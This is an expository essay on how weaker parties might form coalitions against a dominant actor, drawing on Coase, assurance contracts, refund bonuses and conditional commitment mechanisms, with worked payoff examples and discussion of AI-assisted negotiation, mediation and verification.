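# AI negotiation, verification and conditional pledges in coalitions against a dominant actor

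## What stops many weaker actors from uniting, and what might AI change?

Weaker parties can together restrain a stronger one that none of them could restrain alone. Small states ally against a large one, citizens refuse the orders of a ruler who exceeds their legal powers, and suppliers hold out together against a buyer who dictates prices. Yet such coalitions often fail to form, or form and then fall apart. Artificial intelligence may create this kind of power imbalance if one developer or government pulls ahead. It may also help correct one, since software that can search, bargain and audit could do much of the work that slows coalitions down.

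This section considers a world in which many states, companies and organisations have capable AI systems, but one of them, the dominant actor, is stronger than any other single party and seeks control over the rest. It offers the others terms, such as access to its systems in return for exclusivity, data or political concessions. Observers disagree about how widely AI capability will spread. In his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, a Google DeepMind policy lead writing in a personal capacity, expects a large and varied population of specialised AI agents, because running the most general model for every task costs too much. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) worry that a few large firms control the computing power, data and distribution that frontier models need. The coalition problem arises between these two cases, when one party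 leads but the others could still hurt it by jointly refusing its terms.

### Ten actors and a refusal

Suppose ten actors must each accept or refuse the dominant actor's terms. An actor that refuses loses 3, through lost trade or retaliation. If enough of them refuse, the dominant actor backs down and all ten gain 5, including any that gave in. If too few refuse, an actor that gave in gets 0.

An actor that refuses alone loses 3 and gains nothing. If all ten refuse, each gains 5 but still loses 3 by refusing, for a net gain of 2 each and 20 for the group. If one actor signs up to the joint refusal but secretly accepts the terms, the dominant actor still backs down as long as enough others refuse. The secret defector avoids the loss of 3 and ends with 5, while each loyal member ends with 2.

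How much this matters depends on how many refusals count as enough. Call that number *k*.

| Number of others who refuse | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *k* or more | 2 | 5 |

Refusing is better only in the middle row, where the actor is pivotal, meaning that its choice alone decides whether the coalition succeeds. Across the three rows, the expected advantage of refusing is 5 times the chance of being pivotal, minus 3. An actor that cares only about its own payoff will therefore refuse only if it thinks that chance is above 60 percent.

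That condition is hard to meet. If all ten refusals are necessary, an actor is pivotal only when the other nine all refuse. Assuming that the nine decide independently and are equally reliable, each has to be about 94.5 percent likely to refuse before refusing is worthwhile. If seven refusals are enough, an actor is pivotal only when exactly six of the other nine refuse. Under the same assumption, the chance of that is at most about 27 percent, which is too low to make refusing worthwhile, so nobody refuses. Seven refusals would leave the group with 29 (50 in gains minus 21 in costs), more than the 20 it gets from ten, but nobody has a reason to be one of the seven unless something settles who the seven are.

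The seven-refusal case is an instance of free-riding, or enjoying what a coalition achieves without taking on the burdens of joining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates such conflicts of interest from pure coordination problems, in which people want the same outcome but miss it for lack of information. When all ten actors must refuse, the example comes close to pure coordination, because no actor gains by giving in while the other nine hold, but each fears being left exposed. Better information about the others' intentions might be enough to hold the coalition of ten together. It would not be enough by itself when only seven refusals are needed, since an actor that learned that seven others were certain to refuse would happily give in.

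The same entry quotes David Hume's account, from 1739–40, of why a larger group makes all this worse. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not, because they would struggle to work out such a complicated plan together and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

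### The cost of reaching an agreement

Hume's point about complicated plans would hold even if everyone acted in good faith. Economists would describe the problem in terms of transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing an agreement. Ronald Coase introduced the idea in the 1930s to explain why firms exist. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, endorses Carl Dahlman's later division of these costs into search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement. For a coalition, it helps to split the last group, because making a promise believable before anyone acts is different from detecting cheating afterwards. The members then have four tasks, which are to find one another, agree on terms, make their promises believable and detect cheating.

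These costs can prevent a coalition that would benefit all its members. Ten actors form 45 pairs. If every pair must negotiate separately, and each negotiation costs more than about 0.44 in the units of the example, the negotiations use up the whole gain of 20. A thousand actors form 499,500 pairs. A mediator, a neutral person or system that hears all parties and proposes a joint plan, needs only one conversation with each party, which is part of the appeal of automating the role.

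In his best-known argument, Coase considers what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. A rancher's cattle stray and destroy a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher counts it as a cost of keeping cattle. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to the value of the damage to have the cattle stopped, and a rancher who refuses forgoes that money, so the damage is still a cost of keeping cattle. The land therefore ends up in the same use under either law, as long as bargaining is free and everyone knows who holds which rights. George Stigler named this the Coase theorem. Coase treated the costless world as a benchmark and complained that other economists dwelt on it. He was interested in the world where bargaining is expensive. There, people rearrange rights only when the gain exceeds the cost of making the deal, and many otherwise worthwhile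 deals never happen.

### Promises with no court above them

Coase's rancher and farmer live under a legal system that will enforce their bargain. Coase observed that commodity exchanges can police their own members, because the right to trade on the exchange is valuable and the exchange can withdraw it. Retailers and wholesalers scattered across a country have no such power over one another and rely on state law. A coalition against a dominant actor may have neither kind of enforcement. If its members are states, no court can compel them, and if the dominant actor is the government, the courts may answer to it.

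Members then need credible commitments, which are promises that others have good reason to believe because the promiser has made breaking them impossible or clearly unprofitable. In the example, "I will refuse if you do" is not credible on its own when seven refusals are enough, because everyone can see that a member who quietly defects saves 3.

The same difficulty arises in constitutional government. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, whose differences are hard to resolve without central direction. In the model, limits on officials last only where officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Weingast applies it to England's Glorious Revolution, among other cases. For the ten actors, this implies that refusing together once would not give lasting protection,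 because the dominant actor must also expect that they could do it again.

In a bargaining experiment, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014, *The Political Coase Theorem*) varied how far players could commit themselves. Large increases in the ability to commit significantly raised players' total earnings, but small ones did not. Players with little ability to commit cooperated more than the model predicted, while those with a lot cooperated less than predicted. If this carries over to coalitions, a tool that makes promises slightly more believable may achieve very little.

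### How AI might do the four tasks

Several authors now expect AI to reduce transaction costs sharply. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. Because an agent is limited by computing power rather than time, it can open talks earlier, run many at once and keep them going for longer than a human negotiator can.

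The fullest design for finding partners is background networking, one of six technologies described in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* by the research organisation Forethought. Software helpers keep a private profile of what each participant wants, search for others with matching aims and reveal only enough to show whether a contact is worth pursuing. An actor thinking of refusing the dominant actor's terms would value that discretion. Forethought thinks current systems could already support such a tool, but it sees no good answer yet to the main dilemma, which is that letting too many people read the profiles enables surveillance, while keeping them fully private helps hide criminal collusion.

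Krier's most ambitious proposals concern agreeing on terms. Each person would have their own AI delegate, which would negotiate or act for them using detailed information about their preferences. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and announce a single price for accepting the pollution. To stop members from holding out for absurd sums, Krier suggests a bargaining club. In a group of homeowners, for example, each member would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a developer. Krier argues that members would then do best to answer honestly. Because they are all paid at a common price, inflating a figure cannot raise a member's own payment, but it might prevent the deal.

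This looks too optimistic. If a single price has to satisfy every owner, it must be at least as high as the highest figure any owner enters, so the owner who enters that figure can push the price up. In Forethought's own design, delegates talk through a neutral mediator. Forethought concedes that a party will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, as impossibility theorems in economics imply, but hopes to make such opportunities rare or hard to spot. The coalition of ten would have the same problem if some members lost more than others by refusing and members wanted compensation for their losses, since each would gain by exaggerating its own.

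The leading project on believable promises is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), envisages agents that mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. The thesis defines a credible commitment as the ability to bind oneself verifiably to a future course of action, often by cryptography or secure hardware. For example, an agent might prove that it has erased information, or give up some of its own options in a way that others can check. ARIA says that the relevant cryptography is still impractical for many uses, while secure hardware works now but offers weaker guarantees. Forethought focuses on enforcement and describes AI adjudicators that settle disputes cheaply and release or withhold money the parties have placed in escrow.

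Forethought proposes a confidential AI auditor to detect cheating. It would inspect a member's private records and report only its answers to agreed questions. Forethought estimates that this is among the furthest from use of the six technologies, because the valuable versions need very high reliability.

All of this is forecast and design, and the forecasts are not independent. ARIA's thesis cites both Krier and Shahidi and colleagues, and takes its example of delivery vans paying residents for pollution from Krier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. ARIA is funding a test through *Scaling Trust*, which has nearly £50 million. Its Arena, a physical site where AI agents will run small businesses while rival teams earn rewards for exposing weaknesses, is due to open in early 2027. Shahidi and colleagues regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical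 question and give reasons why making transactions easier can backfire. AI-written job applications may flood employers and make good candidates harder to identify, and a single party can pose as many by creating fake identities. Ten governments would know one another, but a coalition of ten thousand small firms could count fake members and wrongly conclude that it had reached its threshold.

### From markets to a dominant actor

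These four authors write mostly about markets and society at large. One benefit Forethought hopes for is protecting larger groups from exploitation by a small few, but it warns in the same document that the tools could help companies collude or plotters stage a coup, and might favour the wealthy by default. None of the four analyses in detail a coalition facing an opponent that wants it to fail, so applying their proposals to that case is an extrapolation.

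Krier recognizes part of the gap, granting that bargaining agents still need a state to enforce their contracts. He also considers the economist Daron Acemoglu's objection that the powerful cannot credibly promise not to exploit their power tomorrow, since nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign. He replies that public prices and automated auditing would make abuse more visible and more damaging to those who commit it. That reply has some force for a government that fears scandal or elections, but a dominant actor that fears neither could presumably ignore the exposure.

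Coase's logic also applies to the dominant actor, which can bargain too. Costless bargaining moves rights to whoever will pay most for them. If control over the ten is worth 30 to the dominant actor, and joint refusal is worth 20 to the ten, then costless bargaining among all eleven ends with the dominant actor paying the ten to comply. They end up richer than if they had given in without payment, but just as much under its control.

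Easier negotiation also does not change the payoffs in the table. An actor that finds partners and settles terms within minutes still loses 3 if the others fail to follow, and saves 3 by defecting if enough of them do. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only if a stated number of others sign, directly addresses the loss from acting without enough partners.

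## How does a pledge that binds only if enough others sign work?

Crowdfunding sites use assurance contracts when they return backers' money after a project misses its target. A coalition's contract would work the same way, except that actors would pledge to refuse instead of pledging money. If too few actors signed, nobody would have to refuse.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the condition's effect with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A lower dike would be useless. A resident might stay home because he fears that too few others will come, or because he is confident that enough will come without him. The fear can stop even people who would never knowingly free-ride. The mayor can remove this fear by announcing that work will start only if enough people gather to finish the dike. A contract's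 threshold determines whether it can also address the second reason for staying home.

### A threshold of ten

Suppose the dominant actor will back down only if all ten actors refuse its terms, and a contract commits each signer to refuse if all ten sign. If everyone signs, each ends with a net gain of 2. If anyone stays out, the contract lapses, all ten give in and each gets 0. Signing is therefore never worse than staying out, and it is better when the other nine sign. The contract makes signing worthwhile if there is any chance that the other nine will sign, whereas refusing without a contract makes sense only for an actor more than 60 percent sure that the other nine will refuse too.

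The contract can still fail. An actor that expects two others to stay out may not sign, because it has nothing to gain by signing. Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a contract that needs 25 signatures, and only one of them produces the good. His formula slightly overcounts because it includes cases where only one signature is missing, and in those cases the person who hasn't signed would gain by signing. Without them, the count for ten actors is 1,014, of which 1,013 fail.

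A small cost of signing, such as a lawyer's fee, leaves only two equilibria, one where everyone signs and one where nobody does. If signing costs 0.1, an actor will sign only if it sees at least a 5 percent chance that the other nine will all sign. Each of the nine then has to be about 72 percent likely to sign, compared with 94.5 percent for an unprotected refusal. The pledge therefore requires much less confidence in the others, but an actor that doubts them too much will still stay out, which confirms the doubts of any others who stayed out.

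Economists disagree about how seriously to take the failing equilibria. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a richer case in 1989, in which people choose how much to give towards a target. According to List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), they found that with a refund, every equilibrium they considered provides the good efficiently. But they considered only equilibria that pass a demanding test of plausibility. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) shows that without such a test, some equilibria fund the project and others do not. In its laboratory experiments, campaigns that offered only a refund failed over half the time.

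### A threshold of seven, and a bonus for failure

If seven refusals are enough to make the dominant actor back down, the contract can set its threshold at seven. The condition protects signers from acting with too few partners, but it does nothing to prevent free-riding. An actor that expects seven others to sign still gets a payoff of 5 by staying out and 2 by joining.

To keep contracts from failing, Tabarrok proposes that a sponsor, whom he calls the entrepreneur, offer everyone the same terms. If the contract fails, the sponsor pays each signer a bonus. If it succeeds, each signer pays the agreed price and the sponsor produces the good. Tabarrok called this a dominant assurance contract, where "dominant" refers to the signers' strategy rather than to a dominant actor. Under the right conditions, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do.

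For the ten actors, a bonus of 0.5 has these effects:

| Threshold | Others who sign | Sign, no bonus | Sign, bonus of 0.5 | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Fewer than nine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ten | All nine | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven | Fewer than six | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Seven | Exactly six | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven | Seven or more | 2 | 2 | 5 |

At a threshold of ten, signing is now better than staying out in both rows. Even an actor who expects the others not to sign will sign to collect 0.5. All ten have the same incentive, so they all sign and the sponsor never pays. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs by promising a payment that then never has to be made.

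At a threshold of seven, the last row is unchanged, but the bonus helps because it gives an actor that expects the contract to fail a reason to sign. General pessimism can therefore no longer make the contract fail. Tabarrok shows that in every equilibrium without randomisation, exactly the required number sign. With ten actors and a threshold of seven, there are 120 such equilibria, one for each possible set of seven signers, and every actor prefers one in which it doesn't sign.

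If nothing singles out a particular seven actors, it is natural to assume that all ten sign with the same probability, the one that leaves each indifferent between signing and staying out. Without a bonus, that probability is about 54 percent, and the contract succeeds about 24 percent of the time. A bonus of 0.5 raises these figures to about 61 and 41 percent. The ten actors' expected total gain, excluding the bonuses, rises from 6.7 to 11.2, while the sponsor pays 1.5 on average. A modest bonus is therefore worth having at a threshold of seven, though the coalition would still fail more often than not.

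Free-riding disappears at any threshold if only members can receive the benefit. Tabarrok's example is a bridge that only signers may cross. Staying out then yields 0 instead of 5, and with a bonus, signing is always best. A coalition that built a shared AI system could restrict access to it in the same way. If the benefit were a dominant actor's retreat, the coalition would find it much harder to exclude non-members, unless it could negotiate better terms for its members alone.

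### Who pays for failure

The sponsor bears the risk. With a threshold of ten, a failed contract has at most nine signers and costs the sponsor at most 4.5. With a threshold of seven, it costs at most 3. In return, the sponsor can charge signers a fee if the contract succeeds. A fee of 0.5 from each of ten signers would bring in 5, and signing would still be every actor's best choice. If the contract succeeded a little under half the time, the fees would cover the sponsor's losses on average, even if every failure cost the full 4.5.

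The bonus also has to exceed what a signer loses by signing, as Tabarrok points out in a note. In a coalition, that loss may be more than a lawyer's fee, since the dominant actor could punish everyone who signed a failed pledge. If each signer lost 1 to punishment, a bonus of 0.5 would no longer make signing the best choice regardless of what the others do. The sponsor would have to offer each signer more than 1 and risk losing over 9 in total.

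A sponsor could insure refusers against their losses instead. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) analyses such insurance for games in which cooperation is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate. Its real-world example is internet routing, where a network that adopts a secure protocol alone bears the cost and gains no security, so adoption stalls even though everyone would benefit if it spread. Full insurance would give the ten actors the same payoffs as an assurance contract and let them act without waiting for signatures. But if nine refused and the tenth gave in, the insurer would owe 27, compared with 4.5 under the bonus scheme.

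Offering a bonus may also persuade doubters. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that sponsors with strong projects are more likely to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it. Investors who understand this take the offer as a sign of quality. By the same logic, a government that offered a large bonus for a coalition would show that it expected the coalition to form.

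A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that people with no interest in the good may pledge just to collect the bonus, and might then try to sabotage the contract. At a threshold of ten this would be easy, because one absentee is enough, and the dominant actor has an obvious interest in finding one.

All these calculations assume that everyone knows what success is worth to everyone else. Tabarrok relaxes this by giving each person a private value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sponsor then does best by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds half the time. Tabarrok says that the sponsor's expected profit grows in proportion to the size of the group. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, another LessWrong post, finds that it grows only with the square root of the group's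 size, and Tabarrok's own profit formula supports this. With 101 people whose values add up to about 50, the sponsor can expect to raise only about 2. In a coalition, the sacrifice that members will accept corresponds to the money raised, so even a large coalition could support only a small sacrifice if nobody knows the members' stakes well.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

The fullest test of these ideas is a 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues with 280 students at Purdue University. The students worked in groups of ten, and each had a private value of between 20 and 100 for a project that needed 300 in pledges. Together, the group valued the project at about 600. For two minutes, students could pledge any amount as often as they liked. They could see the others' pledges arrive but could not withdraw their own. If the pledges reached 300, everyone received their value, including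 those who had pledged nothing.

With an ordinary refund, the groups funded 43.5 percent of projects. The rate was 60.5 percent when contributors to a failed project also received a bonus of 20 percent of their pledge, and 67.0 percent when only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus. The difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant. In failed campaigns, more than two in ten people pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with fewer than one in ten under either bonus scheme.

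The timing of the bonus mattered more for its cost. When late pledges also counted, students held back and then pledged in a rush at the end, sometimes misjudging it. The sponsor paid an average of 21 per project, compared with 13 under the early-only scheme. The study calculated that a fundraiser who collected 300 for a project that actually cost 273 would have earned 15.4 per project with no bonus, 3.1 with the unrestricted bonus and 16.4 with the early one. The sponsor of a coalition would probably do well to reward only early signers. It should also expect some failures, since success rates fell over successive rounds under every scheme.

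*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) shows that when bonuses are proportional to pledges, competition for them raises total pledges to the target, so in theory there should be almost no failures. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), the first laboratory test, found that people respond to the incentives in the predicted direction but with systematic deviations. The pattern fits a model in which people make mistakes more often when they lose little by them. An actor that is only slightly better off signing may therefore not sign.

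In those experiments people pledged sums of money, whereas the ten actors can only refuse or give in. In *Breaking Ground* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok reports a newer experiment by the same three researchers that is closer to the ten actors' problem. Owners of separate assets, such as plots of land that a developer wants to combine, each decided whether to sell. The sale went through only if enough owners agreed, and an owner who held out could earn more than one who sold, just as an actor outside a coalition of seven earns more than a member. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus had increased agreements to sell by 35 percent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. The calculated rise from 24 to 41 percent for the ten actors is similar in size, although the payoffs were different.

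The laboratory evidence for bonuses is consistent, but most of it comes from one small team that includes the mechanism's inventor. In the 2021 study, the students earned about $26 each, every project was designed to be worth funding, and no opponent wanted the campaign to fail. The experiments therefore support the claim that a bonus helps willing parties coordinate, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would hold a coalition together under pressure.

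### A political pledge with a threshold

The best-known assurance contract in politics is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. In the United States, 538 electors choose the president, and most states give all of their electors to the candidate who wins the state. States that join the compact promise to give theirs to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but only once the members together hold at least 270 electors, a majority.

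Maryland became the first member in 2007. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*), bringing the membership to eighteen states and the District of Columbia. Together they have 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold.

The condition has clearly helped states commit. A state that gave its electors to the national winner on its own could hand the presidency to a candidate its voters had rejected, and might get nothing in return. Under the compact, states with four-fifths of the necessary electoral votes have enacted the pledge. Yet every member so far leans Democratic, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Spanberger's Virginia joins the campaign to end the Electoral College* (2026). A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also raises a principled objection, urging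 states to be wary of the uncertainties the compact would bring.

Free-riding probably explains little of the shortfall, since a supportive state gives up almost nothing by enacting the compact. More likely, many of the remaining states do not want it to succeed. The ten-actor example assumes that everyone wants the dominant actor to back down. If three of the ten preferred the dominant actor's terms, neither a refund nor a modest bonus would make them want the coalition to win, and a threshold of ten could not be met.

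### The right to stay away

An assurance contract comes into play once somebody has put an offer to every actor. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, final version published in 2000), Dixit and Olson examine the step before that. They argue that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part. Those who do then bargain without transaction costs and reach the best agreement for themselves. In their model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

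The ten-actor example shows how this can happen. Suppose seven refusals are enough and the actors who come to the talks share the costs evenly. If eight come, they pick seven to refuse, split the cost of 21 eight ways and end with about 2.4 each. An actor that stays away while seven others meet ends with 5. If all ten attend with the same probability, that probability settles at about 57 percent, and at least seven attend only about 31 percent of the time. The coalition therefore fails more than two times in three, even though bargaining among those who attend is free and perfect.

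Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. A government can compel people to pay for a dike, but states have no higher authority to make them take part in a coalition.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) sets out two replies from defenders of the Coase theorem. One is that the example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because nobody has the right to exclude others from a public good, so property rights are incomplete. The other is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why people who can talk freely would fail to settle on one.

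Ellingsen and Paltseva answer both with a case in which exclusion is possible but no equilibrium without randomisation is efficient. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good one together, each gains 8. If one family instead refuses to take part until the cable is in place, the other buys alone, knowing it can sell access later for half its value. It would gain 5 from the cheap cable and 4 from the good one, so it buys the cheap one. The family that held back pays 10 for access worth 20 and so gains 10, more than the 8 from cooperating.

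This makes members-only benefits less likely to end free-riding. The family with the cable has the right to deny access but would lose money by doing so. A coalition that had already built a shared AI system might likewise find it worthwhile to admit latecomers on easy terms, and actors that foresaw this would wait to join.

Ellingsen and Paltseva also question the definition on which the argument rests. Dixit and Olson assume that people can refuse to hear offers indefinitely, and that anyone who does so cannot make an offer beforehand. Ellingsen and Paltseva think the first assumption should be uncontroversial but the second is open to debate. These details matter, because in a later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they use a different model of negotiation and find that bargaining between two parties is always efficient. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, they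 still find situations in which every equilibrium is inefficient. A coalition against a dominant actor nearly always has more than two members, so the objection still applies.

Members have much less reason to stay out of the talks when every member is necessary. If the dominant actor backs down only when all ten refuse, a member that stays out gets 0, as does everyone else, so it has good reason to attend.

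### What AI could add

AI could do much of the work around such contracts. The networking tools that Forethought describes could find likely signers, and a language model could draft terms and adapt them to each party's legal system. The podcast episode *A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests paying the bonus through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money automatically. Signers would not have to trust the sponsor to pay. But the program could not make anyone refuse the dominant actor's terms, and Tabarrok assumes in his model that parties keep to what they sign.

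Better information might help a sponsor most in choosing how many signatures to require. Where private values differ widely, the sponsor has to guess how many people will sign. Tabarrok's calculations show that if values are close together, the sponsor can require everyone's signature and still usually succeed. In a comment under *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, the post's author suggests that artificial general intelligence could predict what each party values, making these contracts more useful. The same predictions would also identify parties that do not share the goal, but would not change their minds. The National Popular Vote campaign, for example, has to persuade states to join even though it has always known which fifty to ask.

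AI could also help design contracts that avoid unnecessary refusals. When seven refusals are enough, all ten actors could sign an agreement under which seven refuse and everyone shares the total cost of 21. Each would end with 2.9, compared with 2 if all ten refused. Because the contract would need every signature, no actor could free-ride by declining to sign. An AI mediator could work out fair shares for members whose costs differ, if they reported those costs honestly. The arrangement would fail if even one of the seven secretly defected.

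The pledge would also depend on a threat that the signers might not carry out. If nine actors signed and the tenth stayed out, the contract would lapse, but the nine could then write a new one among themselves and earn about 2.7 each, which is better than giving in. The tenth could foresee this, stay out and collect 5. When negotiations take years, the nine may not get a second chance, so the tenth has to take the threat seriously. If AI let the nine draft and sign a replacement within the hour, the tenth would have little reason to believe the threat.

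## Can members bind themselves to match what others do?

Members can promise to contribute more when others contribute more, and less when others contribute less. These promises do not require a threat to abandon the whole deal. They suit resistance that can be partial. For example, a country can cut its purchases from a dominant actor by 20 percent or by 60 percent, and a company can withhold some of its data rather than all of it.

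A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose content depends on what others do or promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) contrasts it with an unconditional commitment, such as a step that is hard to reverse. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player commits unconditionally to cooperate, the other can exploit this by defecting, but a commitment to cooperate only if the other does gives the other a reason to cooperate. Conditional commitments are typically harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they bind a party to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

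### Finding the largest deal that fits every promise

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig 2025) describes the current version of the Conditional Commitment Mechanism, which is modeled on the interstate compact. Each party posts a rule stating the most it will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions. This maximum may not fall when the others contribute more. A set of contributions is consistent if no party contributes more than its own rule allows. The mechanism selects the largest consistent set, and each party must then contribute its amount.

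One way to find that set is to start from everyone's top offer, reduce any offer whose condition fails, and repeat until nothing changes. This never lowers an offer below its level in any consistent set, because each reduction removes only what some rule forbids even when the others give the most they still could.

Suppose A will give 2 if the others give at least 4 in total, B will give 2 if the others give at least 3, and C will give 2 if the others give at least 4. When each party offers its maximum of 2, the other two offer 4 in total. This meets all three conditions, so all give 2.

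Now suppose C offers only 1 and asks the others for just 2 in return. A sees a total of 3, so its offer lapses. B can then count on only C's 1, so B drops out, and then C does too. Everyone gives 0, although all three were willing to give something.

A and B can prevent this by each adding a second, smaller offer to give 1 if the others give at least 2. When C offers 1, A falls back to 1. A and C now give a total of 2, so B also falls back to 1. For each party, the others now give a total of 2, so the process stops with everyone giving 1.

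A could also have saved the deal by lowering its original condition from 4 to 3, but that would encourage free-riding. Suppose giving one unit subtracts 1 from the giver's payoff and adds 0.5 to every party's payoff, including the giver's.

| Offers from A and B | If C offers 2, gifts of A, B, C | C's net gain | If C offers 1, gifts of A, B, C | C's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
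| Both give 2 for at least 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| Original conditions plus smaller offers | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

C gains by cutting its offer under the looser condition, but loses by cutting it once the smaller offers are added. The deal still survives if C really cannot give more than 1. The threat to fall back to 1 is also easier to believe than a threat to let the whole deal collapse. Once C has cut its offer, A and B each gain 0.5 whether they fall back to 1 or keep giving 2, but each would lose that 0.5 if the deal collapsed.

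It matters that the mechanism starts from the highest contributions. Heitzig also considers a version that looks for the smallest set of contributions satisfying the promises, and with stepped offers like these, every equilibrium of that version ends with zero contributions.

The package deal from the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn shows how promises can depend on one another in a circle. In Heitzig's reconstruction, the United States decontrols its oil price and cuts oil imports if France cuts tariffs. France cuts tariffs if Germany raises its growth, and Germany raises its growth if Britain cuts tariffs. Britain cuts tariffs if Japan raises its growth and reduces its trade surplus. Japan raises its growth if Canada does, and Canada raises its growth if the United States acts on both oil and inflation. Only the American promise on inflation and the Japanese promise on the surplus are unconditional.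 If each government waited for its condition to be met, only those two promises would be carried out, but if all eight concessions are made together, every condition is met. If one country withdrew its conditional promise, only the two unconditional ones would remain in effect.

That reconstruction benefits from hindsight. The governments had made at least 22 separate demands of one another, and somebody had to find a combination of conditions that would satisfy all of them. An AI mediator could search for such combinations quickly, provided the parties told it what they would accept.

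### What the mechanism guarantees

Heitzig proves that an outcome can be an equilibrium of the mechanism if and only if it leaves every party at least as well off as no agreement would. That includes very good outcomes, but also no agreement itself. To narrow the range, Heitzig considers strong equilibria, in which no group can change its promises together so that all its members gain. These produce exactly the outcomes in the core, where no group could make all its members better off by acting alone while everyone else contributed nothing. In any core outcome, nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

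A core outcome does not always produce the largest total benefit. In Heitzig's example of three countries cutting emissions, the cuts that maximise their combined welfare lie outside the core, so some group would do better by breaking away. Some problems have no core outcome.

The proofs also assume that each party always prefers to give less itself. The ten-actor example breaks this assumption, because a pivotal actor gains by refusing the dominant actor's terms. In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) analyses a variant that covers such cases. In every round, each player posts two offers, one to protect the level already reached and one to propose something better. The mechanism picks an outcome that fits at least one offer from each player, and that outcome becomes the starting point for the next round. If players respond to the previous round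 and avoid offers that others could exploit, the process eventually reaches an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else. In a single round, however, the bad equilibrium remains. Oechssler labels the paper very preliminary.

There is some evidence that people can use simpler versions. Oechssler cites laboratory experiments in which the mechanism worked with groups as large as 15. Oechssler also cites a fundraiser for Ukraine that collected more than €60,000 under a related rule, in which each donor promised to give a chosen number of euros if at least that number of people promised at least as much. But donors to a popular cause are much easier to coordinate than governments facing retaliation.

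### The climate test

The AI for Global Climate Cooperation challenge asked teams to design negotiation rules for simulated world regions, each controlled by a learning agent. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) describe their entry in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. In every five-year period, each region posted a few offers, for instance to cut its emissions by at least 20 percent if the world cut 30 percent, and by at least 40 percent if the world cut 40 percent. The mechanism calculated the minimum cut each region had to make, and the regions then set policies that met it.

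The team called its results in the full climate model "mixed and somewhat inconclusive" and chose not to use them as evidence. It also ran a much simpler game with two regions. Without an agreement, each region cuts its emissions by 30 percent, and their combined payoff is 1.442. The best outcome is a cut of 60 percent each, which raises the combined payoff to 1.496. With the mechanism, the agents reached about 1.47, roughly half of the possible improvement. They could have reached the best outcome if each had offered to cut 60 percent on condition that the average cut was 60 percent.

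Heitzig and colleagues blame the learning algorithm that the organisers supplied. An agent that switches to a good offer sees no benefit until the other agents learn to accept it, so it may abandon the offer before they do. Making the agents partly altruistic early in training did not significantly help. These agents learned by trial and error. A current language model could read the rules and would probably spot the 60 percent offer at once, so the test is weak evidence of how the mechanism would perform with capable negotiators.

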